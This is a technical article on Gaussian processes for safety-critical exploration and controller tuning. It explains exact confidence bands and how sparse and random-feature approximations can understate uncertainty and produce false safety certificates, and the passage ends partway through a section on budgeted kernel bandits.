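# Sparse and Approximate Gaussian Processes in Safety-Critical Exploration

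## How a Gaussian process certifies an action as safe, and why it becomes slow

Safe exploration means learning about an unknown system by acting on it, without taking any action that violates a safety constraint. Examples include tuning a robot's controller and adjusting a brain stimulator's settings for a patient. The learner does not know beforehand which actions are safe, and it must not try unsafe ones to find out.

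A Gaussian process (GP) is a probability distribution over functions which, given data, yields a predicted value and an uncertainty for every action, including untried ones. The learner may take an action if its predicted value clears the safety limit by a large enough margin to allow for the uncertainty. The margin comes from a theorem, so the learner has a safety certificate, which is a proof that, with a probability the user sets in advance, none of its actions violates the constraint. Sui and colleagues turned this idea into an algorithm, SafeOpt, in 2015, and engineers have since run it and its variants on quadrotors, rotary drives and legged robots.

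An exact GP, which uses all n observations without approximation, becomes slow as n grows because its computation time is of order n³. Sparse and approximate GPs are faster because they use a smaller summary of the data or a simpler model, but this changes the uncertainty that the safety certificate depends on.

### One gain and a force limit

A servo press, for example, might have a controller with one adjustable gain x. A higher gain makes the press follow its programmed motion more closely, but too high a gain makes the force overshoot, and a force above the rated limit can crack the frame. Each trial runs the press through one cycle at a chosen gain and records the safety margin (the limit minus the peak force) in kilonewtons. The true margin at gain x is f(x), and the sensor returns y = f(x) + ε, where ε is noise. A gain is safe if f(x) ≥ h, where h is a threshold that the engineer sets,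 in this case 0.

Real tuning problems look much like this. In *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning*, Stenger, Brunzema and colleagues (2026) tuned one feedback gain of a cart that balances a pole, searching between −10 and −2 in runs of 30 seconds. They used Bayesian optimization, which fits a GP after every trial and uses it to pick the next one. When safety matters, performance and safety usually need separate functions. In *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints*, Berkenkamp, Krause and Schoellig (2016) tuned a quadrotor with one model for performance and one for each constraint.

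The learner also needs at least one action that the engineer knows to be safe, since otherwise it could not make a first move. Berkenkamp and colleagues note that engineers can often find such an action through simulation or experience, though the action may perform poorly. For the press, we assume this action is gain 2.

### The prediction and its uncertainty

A GP starts from a kernel, a function k(x, x′) that specifies how strongly the values of f at two inputs are related. A common choice is the squared exponential kernel, exp(−(x − x′)²/2ℓ²), in which the length scale ℓ sets how far apart two gains can be before knowing f at one barely helps predict f at the other. The Matérn kernels, a family with a smoothness parameter ν, allow rougher functions.

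After n trials, collect the measurements in a vector y, the kernel values between all pairs of tried inputs in an n × n matrix K, and the kernel values between a new input x and the tried ones in a vector k(x). With a prior mean of zero, the posterior mean and variance are

μ(x) = k(x)ᵀ (K + σ_n² I)⁻¹ y

σ²(x) = k(x, x) − k(x)ᵀ (K + σ_n² I)⁻¹ k(x)

Here σ_n² is the model's assumed noise variance (n stands for noise), and I is the identity matrix. The mean is a weighted sum of past measurements. The variance starts at k(x, x) and shrinks near inputs the learner has tried. It depends on where the learner measured, but not on the measured values y.

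### The exact confidence band

The standard deviation σ(x) does not yet certify anything. It describes a function drawn at random from the GP, whereas the press has one fixed margin function and only the noise is random. Fiedler, Scherer and Trimpe (2021), in *Practical and Rigorous Uncertainty Bounds for Gaussian Process Regression*, stress this difference for control, where a guarantee has to hold for the actual machine. Moreover, an ordinary 95% interval refers to one input chosen in advance, while a safe explorer checks every input in every round. It needs a uniform bound, which holds at all of them simultaneously. The theorem that supplies one states that, with probability at least 1 − δ, for all x and all n,

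|f(x) − μ(x)| ≤ β σ(x), where β = B + (R/σ_n) · √( 2 ln( √det(I + K/σ_n²) / δ ) )

The underlying inequality goes back to Yasin Abbasi-Yadkori's 2013 doctoral thesis, which the field largely overlooked. *On the Sublinear Regret of GP-UCB* (Whitehouse, Wu and Ramdas, 2023) gives a simpler proof, and *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (Fiedler, Menn and colleagues, 2024) states the confidence band in a form that a safe exploration algorithm can compute from its own data.

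The number B is an upper limit on the norm of f in the reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS), the space of functions that the kernel generates. The norm measures both the size and the roughness of a function. If the function is a sum of terms αᵢk(·, zᵢ), its squared norm is the sum of αᵢαⱼk(zᵢ, zⱼ) over all pairs. Engineers can seldom derive B from what they know about a machine, so *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025) bases safety on other assumptions. The number R limits the noise, which must be sub-Gaussian, meaning that its tails are no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation R. Tokmak, Schön and Baumann (2025), in *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming*, point out that many real systems do not meet this condition.

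Each part of β covers a different part of the error in the mean, which is wᵀy with weights w = (K + σ_n² I)⁻¹k(x). One part of the error would remain if the sensor were perfect, and the other is the weighted sum of the noise. The first part is the inner product of f with the function k(·, x) − Σ wᵢk(·, xᵢ), whose squared norm is σ²(x) − σ_n²‖w‖². By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this part is at most Bσ(x). So B covers the error from measuring f at only some inputs and smoothing the results.

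The rest of β accounts for noise. Because of the ln(1/δ) inside the square root, the band widens slowly as the permitted failure probability δ shrinks. The determinant grows as the data determine more independent features of f, because noise can distort each of them. The ratio R/σ_n corrects for a model that assumes less or more noise than the machine may have.

The proof tracks the exponential of half the squared size of the accumulated noise, suitably rescaled, divided by √det(I + K/σ_n²). This quantity starts at 1, and its average over the next noise value never exceeds its current value. By Ville's inequality, the probability that it ever reaches 1/δ is then at most δ, however long the run lasts, and solving for the noise yields the square root in β. The learner must fix each input before that trial's noise occurs but can use every earlier result, so the exact band covers adaptively chosen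 data. The theorem also takes the kernel as given, so it does not cover a learner that re-estimates the length scale from the same data.

This freedom to adapt requires a wider band. When the inputs do not depend on the noise, there are confidence bounds that grow only logarithmically with n, under suitable conditions on the kernel. Hu and Simchi-Levi (2026), in *Tight Sequential Confidence Intervals for Online Kernel Regression*, proved that no band of the form above can grow this slowly for every kernel once the learner adapts. They used the sum of a linear and a periodic kernel, with a sampling rule that uses past noise to steer the estimate. Under this rule, the error at a point chosen beforehand reaches the width of the existing band, up to a constant, with probability at least 6/11. It is not known whether the same happens with a Matérn or squared exponential kernel alone.

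Another approach avoids B by assuming that f itself is a random draw from the GP. Under this assumption, *Uniform Error Bounds for Gaussian Process Regression with Application to Safe Control* (Lederer, Umlauft and Hirche, 2019) derives a uniform band from a grid over the inputs and a limit on how fast f can change between grid points. The band's probability is averaged over functions as well as noise, so it gives less assurance to the owner of one particular press.

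### Growing the safe set

A safe explorer uses only the lower edge of the band. After n trials it may choose from the set

S_n = { x : μ(x) − βσ(x) ≥ h } ∪ S_{n−1}

where S_0 holds the known safe start. Bottero, Luis and colleagues (2024), in *Information-Theoretic Safe Bayesian Optimization*, use this rule and prove that every point that ever enters the set is safe, with probability at least 1 − δ over the whole run. The proof is short. If the band holds everywhere and always, then f(x) is at least μ(x) − βσ(x), which is at least h. The original SafeOpt adds a Lipschitz constant, a known limit on how steeply f can change, and admits a new input only if it lies close enough to a certified one.

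In a numerical example for the press, the kernel is squared exponential with length scale 1, the noise is R = σ_n = 0.1, B = 2 and δ = 0.01. A first trial at gain 2 returns a margin of 1.5. The determinant is then 101 and β is 5.72, so the lower edge stays above zero between gains of about 1.76 and 2.24. The learner next tries a gain of 2.23 and measures a margin of 1.4. β rises to 5.97, but the uncertainty beyond 2.23 shrinks enough to extend the certified range to 2.48.

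SafeOpt considers two kinds of certified input: those that might enlarge the safe set and those that might be the best. It next measures the one with the widest confidence band. Even a perfect learner of this type may never reach good gains that lie beyond a stretch of dangerous ones, so the theory guarantees only the best action within the region that the learner can reach safely from its starting point.

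### The same band inside a controller

In tuning, one action is a whole run of the machine. A controller that learns while it drives the machine has to choose an action many times a second, and the band then describes the unknown part of the machine's dynamics. A predictive controller, which plans a few steps ahead and replans at every step, can use the band to enclose all the paths the machine might follow and reject any plan whose enclosure touches a constraint. In the 2021 paper, Fiedler and colleagues describe the general approach of treating every model inside the band as possible and finding a controller that works for all of them.

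Other certificates use a scalar function of the machine's state. A Lyapunov function resembles an energy that must keep falling until the state is near its target. Lederer and colleagues combined one with their band to prove that a robot arm settles into a small region around the motion it should follow. A control barrier function is positive on safe states, and the controller must keep it from crossing zero. *Learning Safe Control via On-the-Fly Bandit Exploration* (2025) cites work that builds such functions on GPs. In all of these designs, safety depends on the worst case within the band, so a band that is too narrow undermines the guarantee, as it does in SafeOpt.

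### Information gain, effective dimension and regret

Three quantities recur in the theorems. The maximum information gain is

γ_n = max ½ ln det(I + K/σ_n²)

where the maximum runs over all choices of n inputs. It is the most that n noisy observations can reveal about the function. (Some authors, Hu and Simchi-Levi among them, leave out the ½.) Replacing the determinant in β by its largest possible value gives β ≤ B + (R/σ_n)√(2γ_n + 2 ln(1/δ)), which is convenient for theory. A working algorithm does better to use the determinant of the data it has. On the press, the first trial yields 2.3 units of information and the second, at nearly the same gain, only 1.0 more.

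The effective dimension counts the directions in function space that the data determine:

d_eff = tr( K (K + σ_n² I)⁻¹ ) = Σ λᵢ/(λᵢ + σ_n²)

where the λᵢ are the eigenvalues of K. An eigenvalue far above the noise variance counts as nearly one, and an eigenvalue far below it as nearly nothing. The two quantities belong together, since integrating the effective dimension over all noise levels above σ_n² gives the information gain. Janz, Akhavan and Tsybakov (2026), in *Maximum effective dimension and information gain*, used this identity to settle how fast both can grow. For a Matérn kernel on inputs with d coordinates, their maxima grow as n to the power d/(2ν + d). For the squared exponential kernel they grow more slowly than any power of n.

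Adding tuning parameters therefore makes γ_n grow much faster. Stenger and colleagues report that safe tuning most often uses a Matérn kernel with ν = 3/2. With this kernel, going from 100 to 10,000 observations multiplies γ_n by about 3 for one parameter and by about 22 for six.

Regret is the total value a learner loses over a run by not choosing the best action from the start. For GP-UCB, a standard optimizer that always tries the action with the highest upper confidence bound, the usual analysis bounds the regret after T trials by a multiple of γ_T√T, up to logarithmic factors. *Regret Bounds for Safe Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization* (Amani, Alizadeh and Thrampoulidis, 2020) adapts regret to safe exploration by comparing the learner with the best action that satisfies the constraint with a small margin. Regret contains no term for constraint violations, so a regret bound for an approximate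 GP does not certify safety. A learner that cracks a press on trial 40 may have had very low regret up to then.

### An optimizer can recover from a wrong band

If an ordinary optimizer's confidence band is too narrow, it wastes some trials or settles too early on a mediocre action, but the mistake usually shows up in later data. A safe explorer may never collect later data, because the first action wrongly certified as safe can destroy the machine. Even if the machine survives, the rule for S_n never removes a point, so an input admitted by mistake stays in S_n.

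A band that is too wide does much less harm than one that is too narrow. The safe set grows slowly or stops growing, and the press keeps running at a mediocre gain. An approximation that overstates the uncertainty therefore reduces performance, while one that understates it can void the certificate. Average accuracy, the usual way to judge an approximate GP, does not distinguish between these two errors.

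Practitioners have not always respected this asymmetry. Stenger and colleagues find that most applications set β to a constant such as 2 or 3. In the press example, β = 2 would certify gains from 1.34 to 2.66 after the first trial, a range nearly three times as wide as the theorem supports. In a 2024 paper, Fiedler and colleagues ran SafeOpt 10,000 times on a synthetic function with an exact GP and β = 2, and 2,862 of the runs took at least one unsafe action. That failure rate, above a quarter, is far higher than a safety certificate allows, although the test used a single function and many robots have been tuned this way without harm.

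### Where the time goes

Both posterior formulas contain the inverse of K + σ_n² I. Software uses the Cholesky factor, a lower triangular matrix L with LLᵀ = K + σ_n² I, instead of computing the inverse directly. Finding L takes about n³/3 arithmetic operations. Once L is available, computing the mean at a new input takes about 2n operations. The variance takes about n², because each new input has its own vector k(x), and the program must solve Lv = k(x) before subtracting vᵀv from k(x, x). Computing the determinant in β from the diagonal of L takes little extra work.

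| Observations n | Memory for K | Factorization (n³/3) | One variance (n²) | Variance at 1,000 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 80 kB | 3.3 × 10⁵ | 10⁴ | 10⁷ |
| 10,000 | 800 MB | 3.3 × 10¹¹ | 10⁸ | 10¹¹ |
| 100,000 | 80 GB | 3.3 × 10¹⁴ | 10¹⁰ | 10¹³ |

The memory column assumes eight bytes per number, and the other columns count operations. On a processor that sustains 10¹¹ operations a second, the factorization takes about 3 microseconds for 100 observations, 3 seconds for 10,000 and 56 minutes for 100,000.

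A safe explorer need not repeat the factorization after every trial. Each new observation adds one row to L, which takes about n² operations, so the cubic total is spread over the run. Changing the kernel's parameters would require a new factorization, but the band requires them to stay fixed anyway. The explorer must still store L and perform n² operations for every variance, which it needs to certify an action as safe. An algorithm with a fixed grid of candidates can avoid much of this work by storing intermediate results for each candidate, but a controller that meets a new state in every cycle has no such grid.

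### When safe exploration reaches these sizes

The press will never reach that point. According to Stenger and colleagues, tuning a controller typically takes tens of experiments. With so few data points, an exact GP makes a prediction in microseconds. Fiedler and colleagues likewise noted in 2021 that the data sets in many interesting applications are small enough for standard GP regression, and that many controllers use the GP only offline. For such problems, an approximation adds a source of error without a worthwhile saving in computation.

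By contrast, a fast controller that records one observation per cycle at 100 hertz collects 10,000 in under two minutes and 100,000 in under 17 minutes. At 1,000 hertz, each cycle lasts one millisecond. Computing a single variance with 10,000 observations takes that long on the processor above, and a predictive controller needs many variances per cycle. Accordingly, Zeilinger (2025) names scalability first among the field's theoretical challenges in *Gaussian processes for dynamics learning in model predictive control*.

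High noise also increases n. To certify an input whose true margin is m, repeated trials there must reduce βσ(x) to about m, which takes roughly (βσ_n/m)² trials. With β = 6 and a margin of 0.05, this is 144 trials at a noise level of 0.1 and 14,400 at a noise level of 1. Repeats at one input need not slow an exact GP, because replacing r observations there by their average, which has noise variance σ_n²/r, leaves the posterior unchanged. Noise becomes a computational problem when the inputs keep changing, as the states of a moving robot do.

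Making δ much stricter increases the number of trials only moderately. If B = 2, R = σ_n and the logarithm of the determinant is 20, lowering δ from one in a hundred to one in a million raises β from 7.4 to 8.9 and the number of trials by about 45%. That is a burden for whoever runs the machine, but it would not by itself turn a problem with hundreds of observations into one with tens of thousands.

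When n is large, much of the exact computation may be redundant. With one input variable and a Matérn kernel with ν = 3/2, the effective dimension of 10,000 observations is at most roughly 10 times a constant that depends on the kernel and the noise, but the exact GP still stores and factorizes a 10,000 × 10,000 matrix.

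## How the approximations work and how they distort the uncertainty

Approximate GPs avoid the n × n matrix by working with a limited number of directions in function space. *Sequential Inference for Gaussian Processes* (2026) describes two families. Sparse GPs summarize the data through the function's values at m inducing points, where m is much smaller than n. Basis expansions replace the GP with a weighted sum of finitely many explicit functions. Two methods can predict the same mean but give standard deviations that differ by a factor of nearly a thousand, so the choice of method matters far more for safety than for ordinary prediction.

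### The low-rank kernel behind the sparse methods

Let K_mm hold the kernel values between the inducing points z₁, …, z_m, let K_nm hold those between the n tried inputs and the inducing points, and let K_mn be its transpose. The vector k_m(x) holds the kernel values between a new input x and the inducing points. Sparse GPs build on the Nyström approximation, a low-rank kernel

q(x, x′) = k_m(x)ᵀ K_mm⁻¹ k_m(x′)

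The approximate kernel equals the exact kernel k whenever either argument is an inducing point. The matrix Q of its values at the tried inputs has rank at most m, the number of inducing points, which is why the approximation needs less computation.

The difference k(x, x) − q(x, x) is the variance that would remain at x if the learner knew f exactly at every inducing point. It is zero at an inducing point and grows to the prior variance k(x, x) far from all of them.

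The kernel q also generates its own, smaller function space, which contains only weighted sums of the m functions k(·, z_j). Vakili, Scarlett and colleagues (2022), in *Improved Convergence Rates for Sparse Approximation Methods in Kernel-Based Learning*, describe the approximate mean as a regularized least-squares fit within this space. The approximate mean cannot reproduce the part of f outside this space, called the projection error, no matter how much data is collected.

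*A Unifying View of Sparse Approximate Gaussian Process Regression* (Quiñonero-Candela and Rasmussen, 2005) showed that the main sparse methods of the time perform exact inference under an altered prior, and differ in where they substitute q for k. They all take on the order of nm² operations to set up, then m for each mean and m² for each variance. With 10,000 observations and 100 inducing points, the setup takes about 10⁸ operations and a variance about 10⁴. On the processor assumed earlier, this cuts the time for one variance from a millisecond to a tenth of a microsecond.

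### Subset of regressors

The simplest method, subset of regressors (SoR), uses q everywhere. With A = K_mn K_nm + σ_n² K_mm, its mean and variance are

μ̃(x) = k_m(x)ᵀ A⁻¹ K_mn y

σ²_SoR(x) = σ_n² k_m(x)ᵀ A⁻¹ k_m(x)

If the inducing points stay fixed, a new observation only adds one term to A and one to K_mn y, so the learner can discard the observation afterwards.

The SoR variance never exceeds the exact variance. The exact variance at x is the minimum over all weights w of the prior variance of f(x) − Σ wᵢf(xᵢ) plus σ_n²‖w‖². SoR replaces k with q, which leaves out part of the variance in k and adds none, so the replacement cannot raise this minimum.

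SoR can greatly understate the standard deviation away from the inducing points. Suppose the kernel is k(x, x′) = exp(−(x − x′)²/2), with a single observation y = 0.4 at x = 0, noise variance 0.01, and one inducing point at 0. The confidence band extends β = 2 standard deviations either side of the mean. At x = 3, the kernel value k(3, 0) is 0.011, and both SoR and the exact GP predict a mean of about 0.004. The exact standard deviation is about 1, so the lower edge of the band is about −2. The SoR standard deviation is about 0.001, which puts the lower edge at about 0.002.

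With a safety threshold of h = −0.5, a learner using SoR would certify the action at 3, while one using the exact GP would reject it. Under the exact posterior, f(3) has a 31% probability of being below −0.5.

The problem extends beyond x = 3. The SoR mean is 0.396 k(x, 0) and its standard deviation is 0.0995 k(x, 0), so the lower edge is 0.197 k(x, 0), which is positive for every x. After one measurement, the learner would certify the whole real line, whereas with the exact GP it would certify only inputs within about 0.44 of the measurement.

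SoR's posterior is correct under its own assumptions. With one inducing point at 0, the model contains only multiples of exp(−x²/2), and if a reading at 0 is 0.4, such a function is almost certainly positive everywhere. The confidence theorem for exact GPs would even apply, with q as the kernel, if f belonged to this family, but the owner of a machine has no reason to believe that it does.

### Keeping the true prior variance

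The deterministic training conditional (DTC) has the same mean as SoR but restores the variance that q leaves out:

σ²_DTC(x) = k(x, x) − q(x, x) + σ²_SoR(x)

At x = 3 in the example, q(3, 3) is only 0.0001, so DTC adds back nearly all of the prior variance of 1. The standard deviation is about 1 and the lower edge is about −2, so the learner rejects the action. DTC matches the exact GP here because the only tried input is also the inducing point. In general, the DTC variance rises to k(x, x) as x moves away from the inducing points, while the SoR variance falls to zero.

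The drawback is that the DTC formula no longer follows from one consistent prior. Under DTC, the prior variance of f(x) is q(x, x) if x is among the tried inputs and k(x, x) if it is not, but a GP's prior covariance cannot depend on where the learner has measured. So the DTC mean and variance do not in general correspond to any GP posterior, as Calandriello, Carratino and colleagues (2019) note in *Gaussian Process Optimization with Adaptive Sketching*.

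*Scalable Thompson Sampling using Sparse Gaussian Process Models* (2020) nevertheless calls a closely related approximate posterior a GP. The two statements are compatible because the formulas define a valid distribution over functions, but not one obtained by conditioning a single GP prior on the data. The proof for the exact band therefore does not apply to DTC, which needs its own. Calandriello and colleagues gave one for an ordinary optimizer, along with a rule for sampling the inducing points.

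An early Nyström method for GP regression uses k in more places than DTC does, keeping q only between pairs of tried inputs. Quiñonero-Candela and Rasmussen point out that this mixture is inconsistent and can produce negative variances. If the inducing point in the example moves from 0 to 1.5, the method gives a variance of −7.7 at x = 0. Later authors, including Vakili and colleagues, use the name "Nyström" for the DTC formulas, which do not produce negative variances.

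### The variational method and FITC

Most users today choose a variational sparse GP, which Bui, Ashman and Turner (2025), in *Tighter sparse variational Gaussian processes*, call the de facto standard for large datasets. Michalis Titsias introduced it in 2009. It leaves the prior alone and looks for the distribution closest to the exact posterior among those of a restricted form. The restriction, as *New Bounds for Sparse Variational Gaussian Processes* (2025) explains, is that once the values at the inducing points are known, the data provide no further information about f. The method maximizes a lower bound on the log probability of the data,

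log N(y; 0, Q + σ_n² I) − tr(K − Q)/(2σ_n²)

where the first term is the log density of y under a normal distribution with mean zero and covariance Q + σ_n² I. The second term penalizes inducing points that leave much variance unexplained at the tried inputs.

*Sparse Gaussian Processes Revisited* (2020) notes that for a fixed kernel and fixed inducing points, the resulting mean and variance are exactly those of DTC. The penalty matters when the user also fits the kernel and inducing points to the data. In *Scalable Gaussian Processes*, Lin (2025) describes a later version that processes the data in small batches, which reduces the computation per step to order m³. Until its optimizer converges, though, the reported variance comes from an unfinished fit.

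The fully independent training conditional (FITC) restores the missing variance at the tried inputs as well. It treats the variance that q leaves out at each tried input as extra independent noise, replacing σ_n² I with

Λ = diag(K − Q) + σ_n² I

This changes the mean as well as the variance. An observation far from every inducing point now has less influence, because much of its value may come from parts of f that the inducing points cannot represent. If the learner measures 50 times at one such input, the missing part of f is the same every time, but FITC averages it away like independent noise, so its variance can fall below that of the exact GP.

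The two methods also err in different directions when estimating the noise. In *Understanding Probabilistic Sparse Gaussian Process Approximations*, Bauer, van der Wilk and Rasmussen (2016) fitted both to 100 points from a one-dimensional dataset, using 8 inducing points. The exact GP estimated a noise standard deviation of 0.274. The best FITC fit gave a value near zero, because its extra noise term can account for scatter, while the variational estimate stayed close to the exact GP's. They found that, in general, the variational method tends to overestimate the noise.

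Overestimating the sensor noise can be unsafe, because the confidence band must contain f, which does not include that noise. *Computation-Aware Gaussian Processes* (Wenger, Wu and colleagues, 2024) shows a variational fit with almost no posterior variance at an inducing point in a gap between the data. The fit attributes nearly all deviation from its mean to sensor noise. Fixing the kernel and σ_n in advance avoids errors in estimating them, but a safety certificate can still inherit the low variance at such an inducing point.

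### An inducing point away from the data

At an inducing point, k(x, x) − q(x, x) is zero, so the DTC variance equals the SoR variance, which never exceeds the exact variance. Elsewhere, the DTC variance can be too small or too large.

Moving the inducing point in the example from 0 to 1.5 produces both errors at once. The observation is still 0.4 at x = 0, and β is still 2.

| Method | Input | Mean | Standard deviation | Lower edge | Certified at h = −0.5? |
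|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact GP | 0 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.20 | yes |
| DTC or variational | 0 | 0.37 | 0.95 | −1.54 | no |
| FITC | 0 | 0.04 | 0.99 | −1.95 | no |
| Exact GP | 1.5 | 0.13 | 0.95 | −1.76 | no |
| DTC or variational | 1.5 | 1.13 | 0.29 | 0.54 | yes |
| FITC | 1.5 | 0.13 | 0.95 | −1.76 | no |

With DTC, the learner rejects the input it has just measured and certifies one it has never tried. Since k(0, 1.5) is 0.325, DTC treats the reading at 0 as a measurement of 0.325 times f(1.5), with no error except sensor noise. It divides the reading, 0.4, by 0.325 and shrinks the result slightly, which gives an estimate of about 1.1 for f(1.5) with low variance. FITC includes the variance that DTC omits and matches the exact GP at 1.5, but its uncertainty at 0 is far too large.

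If the variational method were free to move the inducing point, it would not leave it there, because the penalty term is about 45 at this position and falls to zero when the point returns to 0. With thousands of scattered observations and a hundred inducing points, however, no placement removes the penalty entirely. Choosing inducing points from among the tried inputs limits the harm. The exact standard deviation at a tried input is at most σ_n, so an understatement at the inducing point itself is small in absolute terms.

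### Random Fourier features

The second family needs no inducing points. It applies to stationary kernels, which depend only on the difference x − x′. By Bochner's theorem, such a kernel, scaled so that k(x, x) = 1, is an average of waves over some probability distribution of frequencies ω:

k(x, x′) = E[ cos(ωᵀ(x − x′)) ]

The frequencies follow a normal distribution for the squared exponential kernel and a Student's t distribution for a Matérn kernel. The t distribution's heavier tails supply the high frequencies needed to represent rougher functions.

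Random Fourier features replace this expectation with a sample average. The user draws D/2 frequencies and computes two features for each frequency ω, √(2/D) cos(ωᵀx) and √(2/D) sin(ωᵀx). These features form a vector φ(x) of length D, and φ(x)ᵀφ(x′) approximates k(x, x′). For inputs far apart, the typical error is about 1/√D, or 0.03 with 1,000 features. A deterministic grid of frequencies can reduce this error when there are few input variables.

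With Φ as the n × D matrix of features at the tried inputs, the model is an ordinary Bayesian linear regression:

μ̃(x) = φ(x)ᵀ (ΦᵀΦ + σ_n² I)⁻¹ Φᵀ y

σ̃²(x) = σ_n² φ(x)ᵀ (ΦᵀΦ + σ_n² I)⁻¹ φ(x)

Setting up the Fourier model takes order nD² + D³ operations, and each variance then takes order D². SoR has the same form, with K_mm^(−1/2) k_m(x) in place of φ(x). The main difference is that SoR's features decay to zero away from the inducing points, while the Fourier features are waves that do not decay. Because cos² + sin² = 1, the Fourier model's prior variance is correct at every input. In the first example, 1,000 Fourier features give a standard deviation of about 1 at x = 3, so the learner rejects the action.

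### Variance starvation

The Fourier model fails later, as data accumulate. Wang, Gehring and colleagues (2017), in *Batched Large-scale Bayesian Optimization in High-dimensional Spaces*, named this failure variance starvation. They approximated a one-dimensional squared exponential GP with 1,000 Fourier features and observed a function only between −10 and 0.5. The confidence bounds were reasonable with 100 observations, but the variance estimates had degraded by 1,000. With 5,000, the reported uncertainty was very small relative to the predicted mean, even where there were no data. An exact GP given the same 5,000 observations did not have this problem.

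This first cause of starvation is a shortage of degrees of freedom. The model has D adjustable weights, and every weight affects the function everywhere. Data from one region that pin down the weights also pin down the function in regions that the learner has never visited. The loss has a simple average size. Over a long enough stretch of inputs, the matrix φ(x)φ(x)ᵀ averages to I/D, so the reported variance averages to

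1 − d_eff/D

where d_eff is the effective dimension of the data under the approximate kernel. The exact GP's variance averages to 1 over the same stretch. Since d_eff cannot exceed n, 100 observations with 1,000 features cost at most a tenth of the variance on average. With 5,000 observations, nearly all of it can disappear if the noise is low and the function varies quickly.

The number of observations therefore tends to overstate this loss. If a fast controller keeps returning to similar states, d_eff stays small even after thousands of observations, and so does the average loss. A learner that keeps exploring new states uses up its features much faster. *Scalable Bayesian Inference in the Era of Deep Learning* (2024) advises against using random Fourier features for posterior inference because a good approximation often needs far more features than observations, and the exact GP then takes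 less computation.

DTC's remedy does not help here because the correction k(x, x) − φ(x)ᵀφ(x) is already zero for paired sines and cosines. In *Efficiently Sampling Functions from Gaussian Process Posteriors*, Wilson, Borovitskiy and colleagues (2020) explain that waves suit the prior, which looks the same everywhere, but not the posterior, which differs between places with and without data. They kept the waves for the prior and represented the effect of the data with kernel functions centred on inducing points or tried inputs. This produces accurate random functions from the posterior, but a safety certificate needs a bound that covers every possible function.

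The second cause is distance from the inducing points, and it affects SoR from the first observation. As x moves away from these points, every entry of k_m(x) shrinks, and so does the variance, as in the example at x = 3. Adding inducing points near the existing data does not help at a remote input. The first cause also affects SoR, since it has only m degrees of freedom.

Both causes do the most harm away from the data, where a safe explorer looks for new actions. *Gaussian Processes and Statistical Decision-making in Non-Euclidean Spaces* (2022) calls the term "variance starvation" misleading, because the same lack of capacity that makes error bars too small can also make them far too large.

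### Errors that make a certificate false

A certificate is false if the approximate lower edge, μ̃(x) − βσ̃(x), lies above f(x) at an action that violates the constraint. Either a standard deviation that is too small or a mean that is too high can cause this. If the exact band holds, the approximate mean satisfies

|f(x) − μ̃(x)| ≤ βσ(x) + |μ(x) − μ̃(x)|

An approximation can still support a certificate if we can bound how far σ exceeds σ̃ and how far the approximate mean is from the exact one. If σ is at most twice σ̃ everywhere, doubling β compensates for the underestimate of σ.

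No single multiplier can do this for SoR, because SoR can understate the uncertainty by an arbitrarily large factor. In the first example, rejecting the action at x = 3 would require a β of about 456, and rejecting the one at x = 5 would require more than a million. DTC avoids this problem at remote inputs, but it can still fail at closer ones, as in the example with the displaced inducing point. There, the approximate mean at x = 1.5 lies 3.4 reported standard deviations above the exact mean, so a band with β = 2 does not contain the exact mean.

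Errors in the mean can be harder to notice, since the error bars may still look sensible. Wei, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Bayesian Optimization via Focalized Sparse Gaussian Processes*, observe that a sparse GP with too few inducing points for the whole input space tends to smooth the function too much. This is dangerous for a safety constraint when it raises the mean in narrow dips, where the true margin may fall below the threshold. They cite a result that limits the shift in the mean to a multiple of σ(x)√κ, where κ bounds the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the approximate posterior is from the exact one. If κ were known, the confidence band could be widened to cover this shift.

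Overestimating the uncertainty only slows the learner down. In the displaced example, DTC loses most of the information about f(0) from the measurement at 0 and gives a standard deviation of 0.95 instead of 0.10. More inducing points reduce the problem, and Bauer and colleagues prove that adding one never worsens the variational approximation as a whole. Bui and colleagues address the same excess variance by giving the approximate posterior smaller conditional variances at the tried inputs, without increasing the order of computational complexity. Their benchmarks show better overall fits, but the variance at a particular action could still be below the exact one.

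Improving accuracy can remove a safety margin. Quiñonero-Candela and Rasmussen discuss augmentation, which temporarily adds each new test input to the inducing points and takes order nm extra computation per prediction. It fixes SoR's vanishing error bars and makes DTC more accurate. But the test input is then itself an inducing point, so the variance there can never exceed the exact variance, and any remaining error is a dangerous underestimate.

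For a fixed kernel and noise level, Wenger and colleagues' computation-aware GP can overestimate the exact GP's variance but never underestimates it. It conditions on a limited number of weighted combinations of the observations and keeps the true kernel throughout. The excess variance shrinks with more computation.

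## Choosing inducing points by their uncertainty: budgeted kernel bandits

The DTC method can certify an input it has never tried if an inducing point is badly placed. In 2019, Calandriello and colleagues introduced budgeted kernel bandits (BKB), an algorithm that chooses inducing points automatically. After every trial, it draws new ones at random from the inputs tried so far, favouring those with the most remaining uncertainty. They proved that the DTC standard deviation then stays within a constant factor of the exact one at every input, and that a larger multiplier turns it into a uniform band.

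In a bandit problem, a learner repeatedly picks an action and sees only a noisy value of that action. BKB is an optimizer for such problems that has no safety constraint and is evaluated by regret. Safe exploration can borrow its confidence band, which becomes a safety rule in a later section.

### One round of the algorithm

BKB starts with one randomly chosen action, which is also its first inducing point. Each round then has four steps:

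1. Compute the DTC mean μ̃(x) and standard deviation σ̃(x) for every candidate action.
2. Try the candidate with the highest score μ̃(x) + β̃σ̃(x) and record the result.
3. Give each input xᵢ tried so far, including the new one, the inclusion probability pᵢ = q̄ · σ̃²(xᵢ)/σ_n², capped at 1.
4. Flip a separate coin for each of these inputs. Those whose coins succeed become the new inducing points, and BKB discards the old set.

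The user sets q̄ to at least 1. A larger value gives more inducing points and a better approximation. (Calandriello and colleagues include the division by σ_n² in their definition of σ̃², so they write the probability as q̄ · σ̃².) Step 3 reuses the variances from step 1, which were computed without the newest observation. This saves computation and changes the probabilities only slightly unless the noise is very low.

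Drawing inducing points only from tried inputs also focuses the approximation where it is most useful for optimization. As the run goes on, most trials are of promising actions, so most inducing points are too.

### Why the variance is the right sampling weight

The exact GP's mean at the tried inputs is K(K + σ_n² I)⁻¹y. The i-th diagonal entry of the matrix multiplying y is therefore the weight of the measurement yᵢ in the prediction at its own input. Statisticians call this weight the ridge leverage score of that input, ℓᵢ. It is close to 1 if only yᵢ carries information about f(xᵢ), and close to 0 if other measurements already determine f(xᵢ).

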